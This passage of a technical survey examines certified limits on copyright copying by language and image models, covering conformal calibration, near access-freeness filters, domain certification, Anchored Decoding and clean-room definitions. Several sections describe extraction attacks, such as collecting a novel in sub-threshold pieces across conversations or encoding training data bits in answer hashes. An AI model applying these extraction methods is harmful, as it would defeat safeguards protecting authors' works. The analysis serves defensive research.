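Kotte's formula gives only the minimum that a filter must withhold, and a filter with a poor score has to withhold more. If the score carried no information about copying, every cut-off would release a random selection of answers, 10.9 percent of them over the limit. The filter could then meet a 1 percent target only by releasing nothing.

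Disagreement among judges also raises the minimum share of outputs that the filter must withhold. Suppose the average loss is again 10.9 percent, but at most six judges in ten call any given output a copy. M is then 0.6, and the minimum rises to about 17 percent because each withheld output removes less risk.

### Pictures that people judge

*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied a guarantee of this kind to copying in images. It used prompts that make Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, produce near-duplicates of its training images. For each prompt, a language model changed one word or word-piece at a time, starting with those that seemed to contribute most to the copying, and the generator made a new image after each change.

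The score came from the generator itself. Stable Diffusion turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, and at each step the software can compare the model's output with and without the prompt. Large differences tend to indicate a memorised picture. The system goes through the series and selects the first picture whose average difference is small enough.

Ten people compared each generated picture with the original. They marked it "bad" if it was a copy or near-copy, "medium" if it was too different or unrelated, and "good" if it was similar in content and style without being a copy. The guarantee is that, on average, at least a chosen share of the judges would mark the selected picture "good" or "medium".

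A system could meet any such target by always producing unrelated pictures, so Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues also measured how often theirs produced them. They used half of their 52 memorised pictures for calibration and half for testing. On the test half, the results were consistent with the guarantee and a large share of the judgements were "good", so the method avoided copies without simply abandoning the user's request.

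This is an advance on a string filter, which can't check pictures, but the experiment is small. With 26 calibration cases, the lowest risk that the inequality can certify is 1/27, or 3.7 percent. The target is also an average over both pictures and judges, so meeting it would do little for a photographer whose work was copied in one of the pictures. A system could meet a target of 90 percent if one judge in ten saw a copy in every picture, or if all ten judges saw no copy in nine pictures out of ten and a copy in the tenth.

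The judges compared each picture only with the original that its prompt was known to reproduce, so they couldn't notice a copy of something else. The proof also assumes that a stricter cut-off doesn't make copying more likely on average. Changing another word in the prompt could occasionally bring a picture closer to the original. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues argue that this is too rare to matter, but they don't prove it for their prompts.

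The same design could work for text. A system could draft an answer, produce several rewrites, each further from a protected story than the last, and release the first whose resemblance score passes a calibrated cut-off. Each calibration case would be much more expensive, because the judges would have to read long passages instead of glancing at pictures.

### When the data change

Kotte tested how often calibration succeeds, using 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target. The six models had between 3 and 72 billion weights. Their tasks were finding names in text, filling in structured records, and answering open and multiple-choice questions. None of the tasks involved copying, but the mathematics is the same for any loss between 0 and 1.

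With targets of 5 to 20 percent and δ at 10 percent, Hoeffding's bound certified 51 of the 716 combinations, Bernstein's 72 and the betting method 80. The certified combinations stayed within their targets on new data of the same kind. Over five splits of the data, only one of the betting method's 409 certificates failed. Most combinations failed to qualify because the models made too many mistakes. With a target of 10 percent, hardly any combinations qualified except those for filling in structured records, where the average error was about 3 percent.

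Kotte then calibrated on one dataset and released answers on another, again with a target of 10 percent. The system missed the target in 14 of 16 such transfers, and in the other two it withheld nearly every answer. In the four transfers from trivia questions to real Google searches, between 39 and 56 percent of the released answers were wrong.

These tests were severe because the models' error rates on the new datasets ranged from 40 to 84 percent. Even a filter whose score perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of all answers. A milder change in the data could do less damage, but the operator would still get no warning, because the calibration data would look as good as before.

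A copying filter could face this kind of change if users start asking for song lyrics when the calibration requests were about news, or if a developer replaces the model. Liu and colleagues' experiments showed that fine-tuning can also greatly increase how much a model copies. The guarantee is weakest against a user trying to extract a book, who chooses prompts because they get past the filter and so deliberately departs from the calibration cases. A certified limit on quotes still holds after all of these changes.

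Adjusting the cut-off during use doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Kotte tried a method that changes the cut-off after each released answer, depending on whether that answer was right. This method also missed the target in 14 of the 16 transfers. A monitor that was given the correct result for every answer, including the withheld ones, met it in all 16. Kotte also proves that if an operator gets feedback only on released answers, no method that ever releases anything can guarantee the target under every possible change. A company that hears about copying mainly through complaints gets even less feedback.

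### Limiting false accusations

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues use the same mathematics for a different purpose, to test whether a model has memorised a passage. Their conformal test limits how often a passage is wrongly identified as memorised.

The researcher chooses control passages that resemble the suspect passage but can't have been in the training data, like the unseen Wikipedia passages in their experiment. The score is the probability that the model produces the passage when given the words before it. The test then computes

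(1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the suspect) / (number of controls + 1),

and concludes that the model memorised the passage only if this is no greater than the chosen false-accusation rate. With 999 controls and a rate of 1 percent, the suspect has to score higher than all but nine of them. If the suspect were really just another unseen passage, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would get this far at most 1 percent of the time.

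The guarantee is an average over possible sets of controls, and it covers one passage at a time. Someone who tests 10,000 unseen passages at the 1 percent level should expect up to about 100 false accusations.

The test doesn't limit how much copying it can miss. When Cooper and colleagues set the false-accusation rate at about 0.1 percent, the test flagged fewer than 3 percent of the 50-token passages that the model had trained on. The results support no conclusion about the rest, some of which the model may have memorised in ways these prompts didn't reveal. This caution is appropriate for a researcher or an expert witness, who shouldn't claim memorisation without strong evidence. But a filter that released everything the test didn't flag would give an author no assurance against copying.

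To limit what gets released, an operator would have to calibrate the filter on known copies instead of innocent passages, and set the cut-off so that at most a share α of those copies would pass. This would limit the share of new copies that the filter misses, as long as they resemble the known ones.

### When a calibrated bound is the better choice

A calibrated bound makes sense when people can recognise the copying but can't define it in software, and a single failure is tolerable. A company that generates pictures for advertisements might accept that one in a hundred looks too much like an existing photograph, particularly if a designer reviews them anyway. The same bound would be unsuitable for a public chatbot from which people are trying to extract novels.

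The guarantee also has to cover requests that could realistically lead to copying. If a chatbot copies in about one conversation in a million, a filter that releases everything already meets a 1 percent target, so the guarantee is true but useless. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues avoided this problem by using only prompts known to produce copies. A text system could be calibrated separately on requests that name a protected book or ask for a continuation of one, with a limit guaranteed only for that group.

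An operator can also use both kinds of guarantee. The exact filter first removes long quotes, and a calibrated filter then withholds answers that resemble a protected work too closely. Withholding more answers can't create a forbidden quote, so the exact filter's certificate still holds. The operator should take the calibration cases from answers that have already passed the exact filter, since those are what the calibrated filter will receive.

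## Can a limit be proved without a list of protected works?

A developer can prove a limit on copying without listing any protected works, by comparing the model with a second model that was not trained on them. The proof limits only the probability of a copy, so a copy remains possible. It also depends on the second model having had no training on those works, whereas a string filter depends on a complete list of them.

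Vyas and colleagues call this property near access-freeness. They start from the legal rule that infringement requires access to the work. If two poets who have never read each other write the same poem, neither has infringed. A safe model, meaning one trained without a particular novel, is in a similar position, because any sentence it shares with the novel is there by chance. If another model is not much more likely than the safe one to give any particular answer, it can't copy the novel much more often either.

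### The safe model and the bound

For a prompt x, let p(y | x) be the probability that the deployed model gives the answer y, and s(y | x) the probability that the safe model does. The deployed model is k-near access-free if

log₂ (p(y | x) / s(y | x)) ≤ k

for every prompt, every answer and every protected work, where s is the safe model for that work. The largest value of the left side over all answers is the worst-case divergence between the two models, in bits. With k = 10, no answer can be more than 2^10, or 1,024, times as likely as it is under the safe model.

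The same factor applies to any group of answers, because the probabilities of the individual answers add up. If the group is all the answers that copy a work, then

probability of a copy ≤ 2^k × probability of a copy under the safe model.

The group of answers can be "every answer that contains this paragraph" or "every answer that a court would find substantially similar to this novel". The bound holds whether or not any software can recognise such answers. This is the main advantage over a string filter, whose proof covers only runs of identical characters.

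Calculating the bound requires knowing how likely the safe model is to copy. For an exact passage, that probability is the product of the token probabilities. There is no formula for a close paraphrase or a borrowed plot, so someone has to sample the safe model's outputs and check them for copying. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proposes such an audit. It uses the rule of three to get an upper limit on the safe model's copying rate, then multiplies that limit by the certificate's factor to get a limit for the deployed model. With k = 10, it would take about 307,000 samples without copying to show that the deployed model copies a work less than 1 percent of the time, and the result would hold only for the prompts sampled.

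The bound allows copying that the prompt causes. If a user pastes in a chapter and asks the model to repeat it, the safe model will repeat it too, so the deployed model is no more likely to copy than the safe one. Vyas and colleagues consider this reasonable and compare it to pasting text into a word processor. The bound also covers only one answer. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) points out that it guarantees nothing over many prompts.

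### Splitting the training data

Training a separate safe model for every protected work would take far too much computation. Vyas and colleagues instead split the training data into two halves and train a model on each. If each work appears in only one half, the model trained on the other half is safe for it, so nobody has to know which texts are under copyright.

Keeping all copies of a work in the same half is difficult. If a work may appear in up to m documents, the developer needs m + 1 parts to be sure that at least one part doesn't contain it. A page that appears on 1,000 websites would require 1,001 parts, unless the developer first groups documents that share text. A developer can also train the safe model on a small collection of checked and licensed text, or only on text written before the work existed.

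The construction called CP-Δ then combines the two models into one that is close to both. For each answer, it takes the lower of the two probabilities, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose one half of the data contains the ferry article and the other contains the lamplighter novel. On some prompt, one model reproduces the article half the time, the other reproduces the novel half the time, and otherwise they give the same answers with the same probabilities. Neither can reproduce the text it wasn't trained on, so the lower probability is zero for both texts. The remaining answers have a total probability of one half, and rescaling doubles it. The combined model never reproduces either text, and no answer is more than twice as likely as under either original model, so k is 1 bit.

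In general,

k ≤ −log₂ (1 − d),

where d is the total variation distance between the two models, the share of their probability that doesn't overlap. A distance of 0.5 gives 1 bit and a distance of 0.99 gives 6.6 bits. At a distance of 1, the models have no answers in common and no combined model can meet any limit.

Nobody can compute this for every possible long answer, so Vyas and colleagues applied it one token at a time to small language models with 125 million and 350 million weights. The combined models predicted text slightly better than the originals. A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprisal. The average bound per token was 7 percent of the average surprisal for the larger models and 13 percent for the smaller ones. But the prompts were random pieces of training text, and the averages don't show what the bound would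 be on a memorised passage.

### CP-k, a filter on likelihood

CP-k works on finished answers and can protect a model trained on all the data. It needs at least one safe model for each work, such as the two trained on separate halves:

1. Draft an answer with the full model.
2. Compute the draft's probability under the full model and under each safe model.
3. If the full model's probability is more than 2^k times that of any safe model, discard the draft and start again.
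4. Otherwise, release the draft.

This is an output filter with an adjustable threshold, but it compares probabilities, whereas BloomScrub compares strings. A memorised passage is much more likely under the full model than under a model that was not trained on it, while an original passage is about equally likely under both.

Suppose the full model reproduces 30 tokens of the ferry article, giving each token a probability of 90 percent, while the safe model gives each 5 percent. The full model's probability is 18 times the safe model's for each token, which is 4.2 bits per token or 125 bits for the passage. For 30 tokens of original prose, the full model might give each token 30 percent and the safe model 20 percent, which comes to less than 18 bits in total. A filter with a threshold of 50 bits would reject the copied passage and release the original prose.

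The guarantee is slightly weaker than the threshold suggests:

probability of a copy ≤ (2^k / ν) × probability of a copy under the safe model,

where ν is the acceptance rate, the share of drafts that pass on that prompt. Discarding drafts makes the remaining answers more likely. If half the drafts pass, each answer that can pass becomes twice as likely as before, which adds 1 bit to the limit. In the ferry example, a threshold of 50 bits and an acceptance rate of one half limit the probability of the recital to about 2 in 10^24. Without the filter it was about 4 percent.

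Lowering the threshold also lowers the acceptance rate, so it doesn't always give a stronger guarantee. Vyas and colleagues suggest setting k at the median ratio, so that half of all drafts pass. The acceptance rate ν also limits the effect on quality, since the filtered model's total variation distance from the full model is at most 1 − ν.

A low acceptance rate affects computing time more than it affects the bound. If a prompt makes the model recite the article 99.9 percent of the time, only one draft in a thousand passes. This adds 10 bits to the limit, but the probability of the recital is still below 1 in 10^20. However, the system needs a thousand drafts on average to answer one request, and a user could choose such prompts to waste the operator's money. If the model recites the article every time, the loop never ends.

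Allowing the system to refuse solves this. In any one attempt, the chance that the system drafts and accepts a particular answer is at most 2^k times that answer's probability under the safe model. If the system refuses after T failed attempts, the total is at most

T × 2^k × probability under the safe model.

The limit no longer depends on the acceptance rate, so the operator doesn't have to know that rate for every prompt, including hostile ones. Allowing six attempts adds only 2.6 bits to the limit. The published version of CP-k has no refusal step.

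A sharp threshold also treats two nearly identical ratios differently if they fall on opposite sides of it. A smoother version releases a draft above the threshold with probability 2^k times the safe model's probability of the draft divided by the full model's. A draft just over the threshold then usually passes, and the guarantee has the same form.

Vyas and colleagues tested CP-k on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. They added many copies of two other images, which made up about 2 percent of the training data, and the generator reproduced both. The ratios fell into two separate groups, with all the generated copies in the higher one. A threshold of 500 bits rejected 3.5 percent of the generated pictures, and none of the 2,000 pictures sampled from the filtered model was a copy.

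Vyas and colleagues estimate that a safe model would produce a particular image of this kind with a probability of about 2^−7680. Even a factor of 2^501 therefore leaves the limit on the probability of an exact copy below 2^−7000. The estimate doesn't cover copies with a few changed pixels, which also look like the original and are so numerous that their total probability is much higher.

CP-k needs the exact probability of each draft under every model involved, whereas BloomScrub needs only the text.

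### Domain certification

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) developed VALID, a similar filter that can refuse, in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*. Its purpose is to keep chatbots on topic, for example to stop a health service's chatbot from helping with tax fraud when a user adds a string of symbols that defeats its safety training.

VALID compares the main model with a guide model, a small model trained only on text about the permitted topic. The guide computes the probability of the answer without seeing the prompt. If the main model's probability is too high relative to the guide's, the system discards the answer and tries again. After T failures, it abstains.

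The threshold must grow with the length of the answer. In one of Emde and colleagues' examples, the main model gives every token a probability of 10 percent, while the guide gives 5 percent to on-topic tokens and 1 percent to off-topic ones. The log ratio is 1 bit per token for on-topic answers and 3.3 bits per token for off-topic ones. A fixed threshold of 10 bits would reject an on-topic answer of 11 tokens and release an off-topic answer of three tokens. A threshold of 2 bits per token separates on-topic from off-topic answers at any length.

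With a threshold of k bits per token, the guarantee for an answer y of N tokens is that, for every prompt,

probability of y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × probability of y under the guide.

The limit doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise it. Near access-freeness is weaker in this respect, because a prompt that contains the work makes the safe model likely to repeat it. But ignoring the prompt also causes errors. "Once a year" is a good answer to a question about tax returns and a bad one to a question about how often to shower, and the guide treats it the same in both cases.

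Nobody can list every off-topic answer, so Emde and colleagues calculate the limit for each answer in a test collection and use the highest as the certificate for the topic. An off-topic answer outside the collection could have a higher limit. The certificate also applies to each answer separately, so a million off-topic answers with a limit of 10^−10 each could have a combined probability of up to 1 in 10,000.

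In the medical test, the main model was Llama 3 8B and the guide had 184 million weights. When every off-topic test answer was held to a limit of 10^−5 and the system had a single attempt, it rejected 15 percent of on-topic answers. Emde and colleagues also tested the system on medical research questions, counting an answer as correct only if the filter accepted it. The score fell from 73.4 percent without a certificate to 66.7 percent at a limit of 10^−5 and 47.7 percent at 10^−10.

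A guide trained only on licensed text could turn VALID into a copying filter. The guide's poor general knowledge did little harm in these tests because medical and off-topic text are easy to tell apart. A protected novel and an original story in the same genre are much more alike, so a copying filter would probably have to reject more good answers to meet the same limit.

### Anchored Decoding

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) applies its limit while the model writes, so it never has to discard a draft or refuse. It combines a large "risky" model trained on mixed data with a small safe model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it uses the probabilities closest to the risky model's that stay within a set divergence from the safe model's. These are a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities. If the risky model is already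 within the limit, the system uses it unchanged.

The divergences at each token add up over the answer, so an allowance of k per token gives a total budget of K = kT for an answer of up to T tokens. Most tokens use less than their allowance because the models largely agree on them, and the system saves the rest for later. At the t-th token, the allowance is

tk − (divergence used so far) − (prefix debt),

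or zero if this is negative. With k = 1 and no debt, if the first ten tokens use 0.2 each, the eleventh can use up to 9.

The prefix debt keeps the system closer to the safe model when the prompt looks memorised. It is the average of the five largest log-ratios of the risky model's probability to the safe model's across the tokens in the prompt. With a debt of 4 and k = 1, the first four tokens come from the safe model alone. He et al. added the debt because they found that copying tends to start early in an answer.

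The tests used passages from 16 novels and six measures of verbatim and near-verbatim copying. Copying reduction is the share of the gap in copying between the risky and safe models that a method closes. The table gives the best scores each method achieved while closing at least 75 percent of that gap, with Llama 3.1 70B as the risky model and TinyComma 1.8B as the safe one. Factuality is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. A language model scored fluency from 1 to 5.

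| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Safe model alone | 0.09 | 3.00 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| R-CAD | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" and "of" from a small model and all others from the large one, which interrupts recitation. CP-Fuse also builds on near access-freeness. It blends two models trained on separate data, and at each token it minimizes the larger of the blend's divergences from the two models. It has no adjustable budget. It scored low here partly because the test paired a strong model with a weak one, while CP-Fuse assumes two equally good models.

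Anchored Decoding also had the highest scores with the other five pairs of models, though its lead over TokenSwap in factuality was sometimes small. It ran 1.1 times slower than the risky model alone, compared with 1.3 times for CP-Fuse and TokenSwap.

### Worst-case and average budgets

The 75 percent reduction is a measured result. The guarantee that follows from the budget depends on whether the budget limits the worst-case or the average divergence. Anchored Decoding normally limits the average (the KL divergence), which is the log-ratio averaged over the answers the system gives. A worst-case version, also presented by He and colleagues, had better fluency but lower factuality in their tests.

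Divergence here is in nats, which use natural logarithms, so a worst-case budget of K nats allows a factor of e^K. Suppose the budget is 1 nat per token and answers can be up to 200 tokens long, so K = 200. Suppose also that the safe model's surprisal on a protected passage is 3 nats per token, so it gives each token a probability of about 5 percent.

If the passage is 200 tokens long, its total surprisal is 600 nats and the safe model produces it with a probability of e^−600. A worst-case budget limits the deployed model to

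e^(200 − 600) = e^−400,

which is effectively zero. With an average budget, the limit is only about

(200 + ln 2) / 600 = 0.33.

The average budget is so weak because a system could recite the passage one time in three and otherwise behave exactly like the safe model. Each recital has a log-ratio of about 600 and the other answers have log-ratios near zero, so the average is about 200. Vyas and colleagues prove a stronger bound for average budgets, but it applies only if the log-ratio nearly always stays close to its average, and this system doesn't meet that condition.

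If the passage is 50 tokens long, its surprisal is 150 nats, which is less than the budget. The worst-case formula gives e^50 and the average formula gives 1.34. Both are above 1, so neither limits the probability of copying.

Saving unused budget causes this problem. A passage at the start of an answer can use only the 50 nats accumulated by its end, so the worst-case limit there is e^−100. But after 150 tokens on which the models agree, the system has saved enough to recite the passage in full. A fixed worst-case allowance of 1 nat per token, with no saving, would keep the limit at e^−100 given the text before the passage, wherever the passage appeared. He and colleagues tried a fixed allowance for their average budget and found it gave a worse balance between copying and quality.

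Vijayavallabh checked the published budgets against 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each. The median surprisal under TinyComma was 205 nats, or 3.2 per token. Vijayavallabh reports that the designers set the budget at 3 nats per token, which allows 600 nats for a 200-token answer. Every passage had a surprisal below 600 nats, so the certificate could not rule out copying any of them.

At 0.5 nats per token, the certificate limits the probability of a typical 50-token passage to 63 percent. In Vijayavallabh's main test, language models acting as judges found no improvement over the safe model alone at that setting, but they did find one when the same risky model ran with the designers' sampling settings. The main judge was unreliable, because it gave the same verdict on only about a third of comparisons when the order of the two answers changed.

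Anchored Decoding prevents more copying in practice than its certificate proves. Across nine pairs of models, Vijayavallabh found that recitation began only when the budget per token reached 0.88 to 1.17 times the passage's surprisal per token. With a budget of 1 nat per token and a surprisal of 3 nats per token, a user would probably see little copying, but the certificate does not guarantee this.

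### Choosing among the safe model's drafts

Vijayavallabh also describes a method whose budget doesn't grow with the length of the answer. The safe model writes n drafts, and any rule can pick which one to release. The system can release an answer only if at least one draft was that answer, so the answer's probability is at most n times its probability under the safe model. With 64 drafts, the worst-case budget is ln 64, or 4.2 nats, for an answer of any length. The limit for the 50-token passage above is then about 10^−63.

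This method doesn't use the risky model, so its answer can't be better than the safe model's best draft. Picking the most common answer among 32 drafts raised the score of Comma 7B, an openly licensed model, from 32 to 55 percent on school mathematics problems. But choosing among drafts can't supply facts that the model never learned. On trivia questions, this method scored 19 percent, while Anchored Decoding scored 62 percent with a budget so large that it simply ran the risky model. On a server that runs only the safe model, generating 64 drafts also took about 22 times as much compute as generating one answer with Anchored Decoding.

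### A complete list or a clean safe model

Unlike a string filter, a safe model can protect works that the operator has never heard of, as long as they weren't in its training data. If the safe model was trained on a protected work, the proof still holds, but the limit may be too high to be useful, because it is a small multiple of the safe model's own probability of reproducing the work. When Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, choosing among 64 drafts made them leak up to seven times as much as using a single draft.

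It is difficult to keep protected text out of a safe model's training data because other people quote it. He et al. warn that famous lines can get into openly licensed data through blog posts and forums. Vijayavallabh tested six models trained on openly licensed text and found no leaks of the protected passages. Two OLMo 2 models, whose training data is public but comes largely from the web, did leak some, one up to 2 of 50 passages and the other up to 6. This test requires the protected passages, so an operator who wants to check a safe model still needs a list of protected works.

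For works the operator can list, string matching takes less computation and protects much shorter passages. A 50-character quote is about 11 tokens, or 33 nats at the surprisal used above, so a budget of 200 nats gives no guarantee against copying it. In Vijayavallabh's tests, a memorising model reproduced 42 percent of the listed text nearly word for word without MemFree and 2 percent with it. MemFree did not intervene on any of 850 ordinary prompts.

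An operator can use both methods by having a string filter check the output of a near access-free system. Replacing an answer with a fixed refusal doesn't make any copy more likely, so both guarantees hold. But if the answer is instead rewritten by a model trained on protected works, that model could add a passage from a work that isn't on the list, which neither guarantee would cover. To keep both guarantees, the operator would have to refuse without rewriting or use a rewriting model that meets the same near access-free limit.

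## Does the guarantee survive many requests?

A limit on each answer doesn't limit what a user can collect over many answers. If the length threshold is 50 characters, an answer may contain 49 consecutive characters of a listed article. In principle, 103 such answers could cover an article of 5,000 characters, and about 10,200 could cover a novel of 500,000. Limits relative to a safe model also weaken over many answers, although the arithmetic is different.

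### Collecting an article in pieces

The certificate does set a minimum on the effort involved. Since no answer contains a run of τ characters from the list, anyone who assembles a passage of L characters from the system's answers needs at least

L / (τ − 1) pieces, rounded up.

The 5,000-character article splits into 103 pieces at a threshold of 50 characters and 51 at a threshold of 100. The user may need fewer answers than pieces, because one answer can contain several 49-character quotes separated by other text.

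These figures describe what the filter permits and don't predict what a user would get. The model must have memorised the article or be able to open it, and the user has to make it output the right few words each time, for example words 1 to 8 and then words 9 to 16. Models miscount, and a piece that reaches 50 characters goes to the rewriting model. If nine in ten came out right, though, the user would still have about 93 of the 103 pieces. Zhang and colleagues scored each answer on its own, so their results don't show how often this would work.

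An operator could make copying a text piece by piece harder by checking each answer together with the end of the previous one, which would catch pieces requested in order. The user could avoid this check by requesting the odd-numbered pieces in one conversation and the even-numbered ones in another.

### How budgets add up

Near access-freeness allows each answer to be at most 2^k times as likely as it is under a safe model. Over several answers these factors multiply, so the budgets in bits add up. After q answers, the probability of any particular series of answers is at most

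2^(qk) × its probability under the safe model,

even if the user chooses each prompt after reading the earlier answers.

How much copying this allows depends on the size of the pieces. Suppose k is 10 bits and the safe model's surprisal on the ferry article is 4.3 bits per token (the 3 nats used earlier). A 50-character piece is about 11 tokens, or 48 bits, so the system produces it with a probability of at most 2^−38. But two tokens come to only 8.7 bits, which is within the 10-bit budget, so the guarantee allows the system to supply them every time. The article has about 1,100 tokens, so 550 such answers could cover it.

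A budget for each token that stayed well below that token's surprisal would hold up better over many requests, because even a request for the next word would usually fail. In Vyas and colleagues' language experiment, the average bound was well below the average surprisal. They extrapolate that the probability of copying a text falls exponentially with its length, but add that their assumptions won't strictly hold. Those assumptions seem most likely to fail on a memorised passage, where the two models differ most.

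A user who wants a whole passage in one answer can also keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one copy in q independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^q.

A chance of one in a million per answer grows to about 1 percent after 10,000 attempts and 63 percent after a million.

### Models that satisfy the definition and still copy

Aloni Cohen proves in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* that a model can be k-near access-free, for any k above zero, and still leak all of its training data.

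The proof treats the training data as one long string of bits and uses a safe model that ignores the prompt and outputs random bits. Suppose k is 8. The deployed model answers the prompt "1" with the first eight bits of its training data, the prompt "9" with the next eight, and so on. The safe model would produce the same eight bits with probability 2^−8, or 1 in 256, so every answer reaches the budget without exceeding it. Eight bits can encode one character, so a user could obtain the ferry article in 5,000 answers.

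A smaller budget slows this extraction but does not prevent it. At k = 0.1, the model can answer with a single bit that is correct 53.6 percent of the time. By repeating each prompt about 1,000 times and taking the more common answer, the user can determine one bit with 99 percent confidence.

Cohen notes that the construction can be adapted to safe models more realistic than one that outputs random bits. The deployed model would write ordinary answers, slightly favouring those whose hash encodes the next bit of the training data. The user would hash each answer and decode the bits. The answers could also pass a string filter, since they wouldn't have to quote anything.

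Vyas and colleagues had argued that leaking a few bits might violate someone's privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright, which protects only works with a minimum of original content. That argument is reasonable for one answer, but Cohen's construction shows that a few bits per answer can add up to the whole work.

Another of Cohen's constructions needs only one prompt, and that prompt contains none of the author's wording. Copyright doesn't cover ideas, so anyone may describe the plot of the lamplighter novel. Suppose a developer trains models by a method that also builds a lookup table, in which a description of each work's ideas leads to its full text. The developer splits the data in two and combines the resulting models with CP-Δ, which keeps the lower of their two probabilities:

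1. The user enters the description of the novel.
2. The model trained on the half with the novel finds it in its table. It gives the novel a probability of 1 and every other answer a probability of 0.
3. The other model has no such entry and answers as an ordinary language model would, giving every possible text, including the novel, at least some tiny probability.
4. The lower probability is 0 for every answer except the novel. Rescaling raises the novel's probability to 1.

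The combined model therefore outputs the whole novel every time. Vyas and colleagues' theorem still holds, because it sets a separate k for each prompt. On this prompt the two models' output distributions hardly overlap, so k is so large that the guarantee puts no useful limit on copying.

Fixing k in advance and letting the system refuse would prevent this. The novel is far more than 2^k times as likely under the first model as under the second, so a filter like CP-k would reject it every time. But a user could still collect the training data a few bits at a time, because each answer would be within the k-bit limit.

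Both models are artificial, since a developer would have to build them this way, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may still protect works in many natural settings. Cohen objects to the definition because it is supposed to guarantee protection for any model that satisfies it. There is also some evidence from a real image generator. Cohen reports that Li, Shen and Kawaguchi raised the rate of copying from 0.40 to 13.64 percent under a variant of CP-k by repeating a prompt and keeping the closest result.

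Vyas and colleagues anticipate part of this criticism. They state their bound for a single prompt and write that their work cannot guarantee the absence of infringement in all settings. Cohen proves that the gap can be as large as the entire training set.

### The clean-room definition

Cohen calls a training method "tainted" if a single fixed procedure, given only the ideas of a work in the training data, produces a copy of something in that data more than 99 percent of the time, whatever the data is. Whoever follows this procedure can't be to blame for the copying, because nobody could know the wording of every possible training set in advance. Both constructions above are tainted. A useful guarantee has to exclude tainted methods, and Cohen proposes a guarantee that excludes them under the mild assumption that the same ideas can be expressed in many dissimilar ways.

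The proposal borrows from clean-room design, a reverse-engineering practice. A company that wants a compatible product gives its engineers a specification but never shows them the original. Even if their product resembles the original, they can't have copied it.

Cohen applies this to a user who may send any number of prompts, draw on any outside knowledge and edit the results into a final work. The definition compares two situations:

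- In the real world, the user works with the model as trained.
- In the clean room, the same user works with a model trained by the same method, but on data without a particular protected work or anything derived from it.

A user is β-blameless if their chance of producing something substantially similar to the work the developer leaves out is at most β in the clean room, whichever work that is. This must also hold for all protected works that the training data never gave access to. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user's probability of copying any protected work in the real world is at most κ.

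The definition applies to the user's final work, so a copy assembled from 103 answers counts as a copy. The user's intent doesn't matter, so someone who sends a million prompts asking for a novel, none of them containing its text, can still be blameless if the same prompts would almost never produce it in the clean room. But a user is not blameless if they paste in a chapter and ask the model to repeat it, because the clean-room model would repeat it too.

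### What differential privacy adds

A training method can meet this definition through differential privacy, which limits how much any one item of training data can affect the result. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that differ by one item. A method is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

P(method produces a model in S from D) ≤ e^ε × P(method produces a model in S from D′) + δ.

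Developers usually achieve this by adding random noise during training. The same bound then applies to anything a user does with the finished model, however many prompts they use. More attempts can still raise the risk, because the user has more chances to produce the work by accident in the clean room. But the multiplier stays at e^ε, whereas under near access-freeness it grows with every answer.

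The link to copying also requires what Cohen calls a golden dataset, in which at most one item derives from any protected work. Removing a work then changes the data by at most one item, so a blameless user copies that work in the real world with a probability of at most e^ε × β + δ. Adding this up over the N protected works in the data, and adding β for all the others, gives

κ = (e^ε × N + 1) × β + N × δ.

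Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β of about one in a million or one in a billion. The table shows the resulting limit on copying if δ is negligible.

| Protected works in the data | ε | Limit if β is one in a million | Limit if β is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 5 | none | 3% |
| 200,000 | 1 | 54% | 0.05% |
| 20,000 | 5 | none | 0.3% |
| 20,000 | 1 | 5% | 0.005% |

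Cohen's example has 200,000 works and an ε of 5. Someone writing a wedding toast might accept a 10 percent risk of copying, which by the formula requires a β of about 3 × 10^−9. A famous novelist who accepts only a one-in-a-billion risk needs a β of about 3 × 10^−17. (The paper prints 10^−6 and 10^−15, which don't follow from its formula.) Cohen advises the novelist not to use the model if they can't be that careful.

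The factor N is probably larger than necessary. A user who asks for a realistic picture of a bird won't accidentally get the Cat in the Hat, so for any given request, most works in the data are at no risk of being copied. Cohen expects that a proof that counted only works with related ideas would give much tighter limits.

Golden data is harder to obtain. The condition covers parodies, translations and reviews that quote a work. Licensing them doesn't help, because a model can learn an author's expression from licensed copies and reproduce it without a licence. If three items derive from the same novel, the factor for that novel rises from e^5, about 148, to e^15, about 3.3 million. Cohen thinks building a golden dataset of tens of thousands of items is feasible but expensive, and building one large enough to train a general-purpose model from scratch is hopeless.

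The method is therefore better suited to fine-tuning an existing model, but the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the existing model has already memorised a novel, the clean-room model has too, so a user who gets the novel from it doesn't count as blameless.

Nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless. Cohen admits to having no good argument that people can avoid being influenced by works they know, but strongly believes that they do so every day. As a more practical rule, Cohen suggests that the provider should pay for infringement if the copied work appears too often in the training data, which experts could establish in court.

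Elkin-Koren and three co-authors object to both approaches, according to Cohen. They argue that such guarantees are too strict because they also restrict the use of facts and public-domain text, and too lenient when many items in the data share one work's expression. Cohen agrees but prefers to err on the strict side, and the requirement for golden data addresses the problem of shared expression.

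### A limit on the total for each user

An operator with a string filter could instead limit how much of each work a user receives in total, say to 500 characters. Before releasing an answer, the filter would find where each match occurs in the protected work and add those characters to the ones the user has already received. If the total exceeded 500, the system would rewrite the answer or refuse. The certificate would then cover every series of requests from one account.

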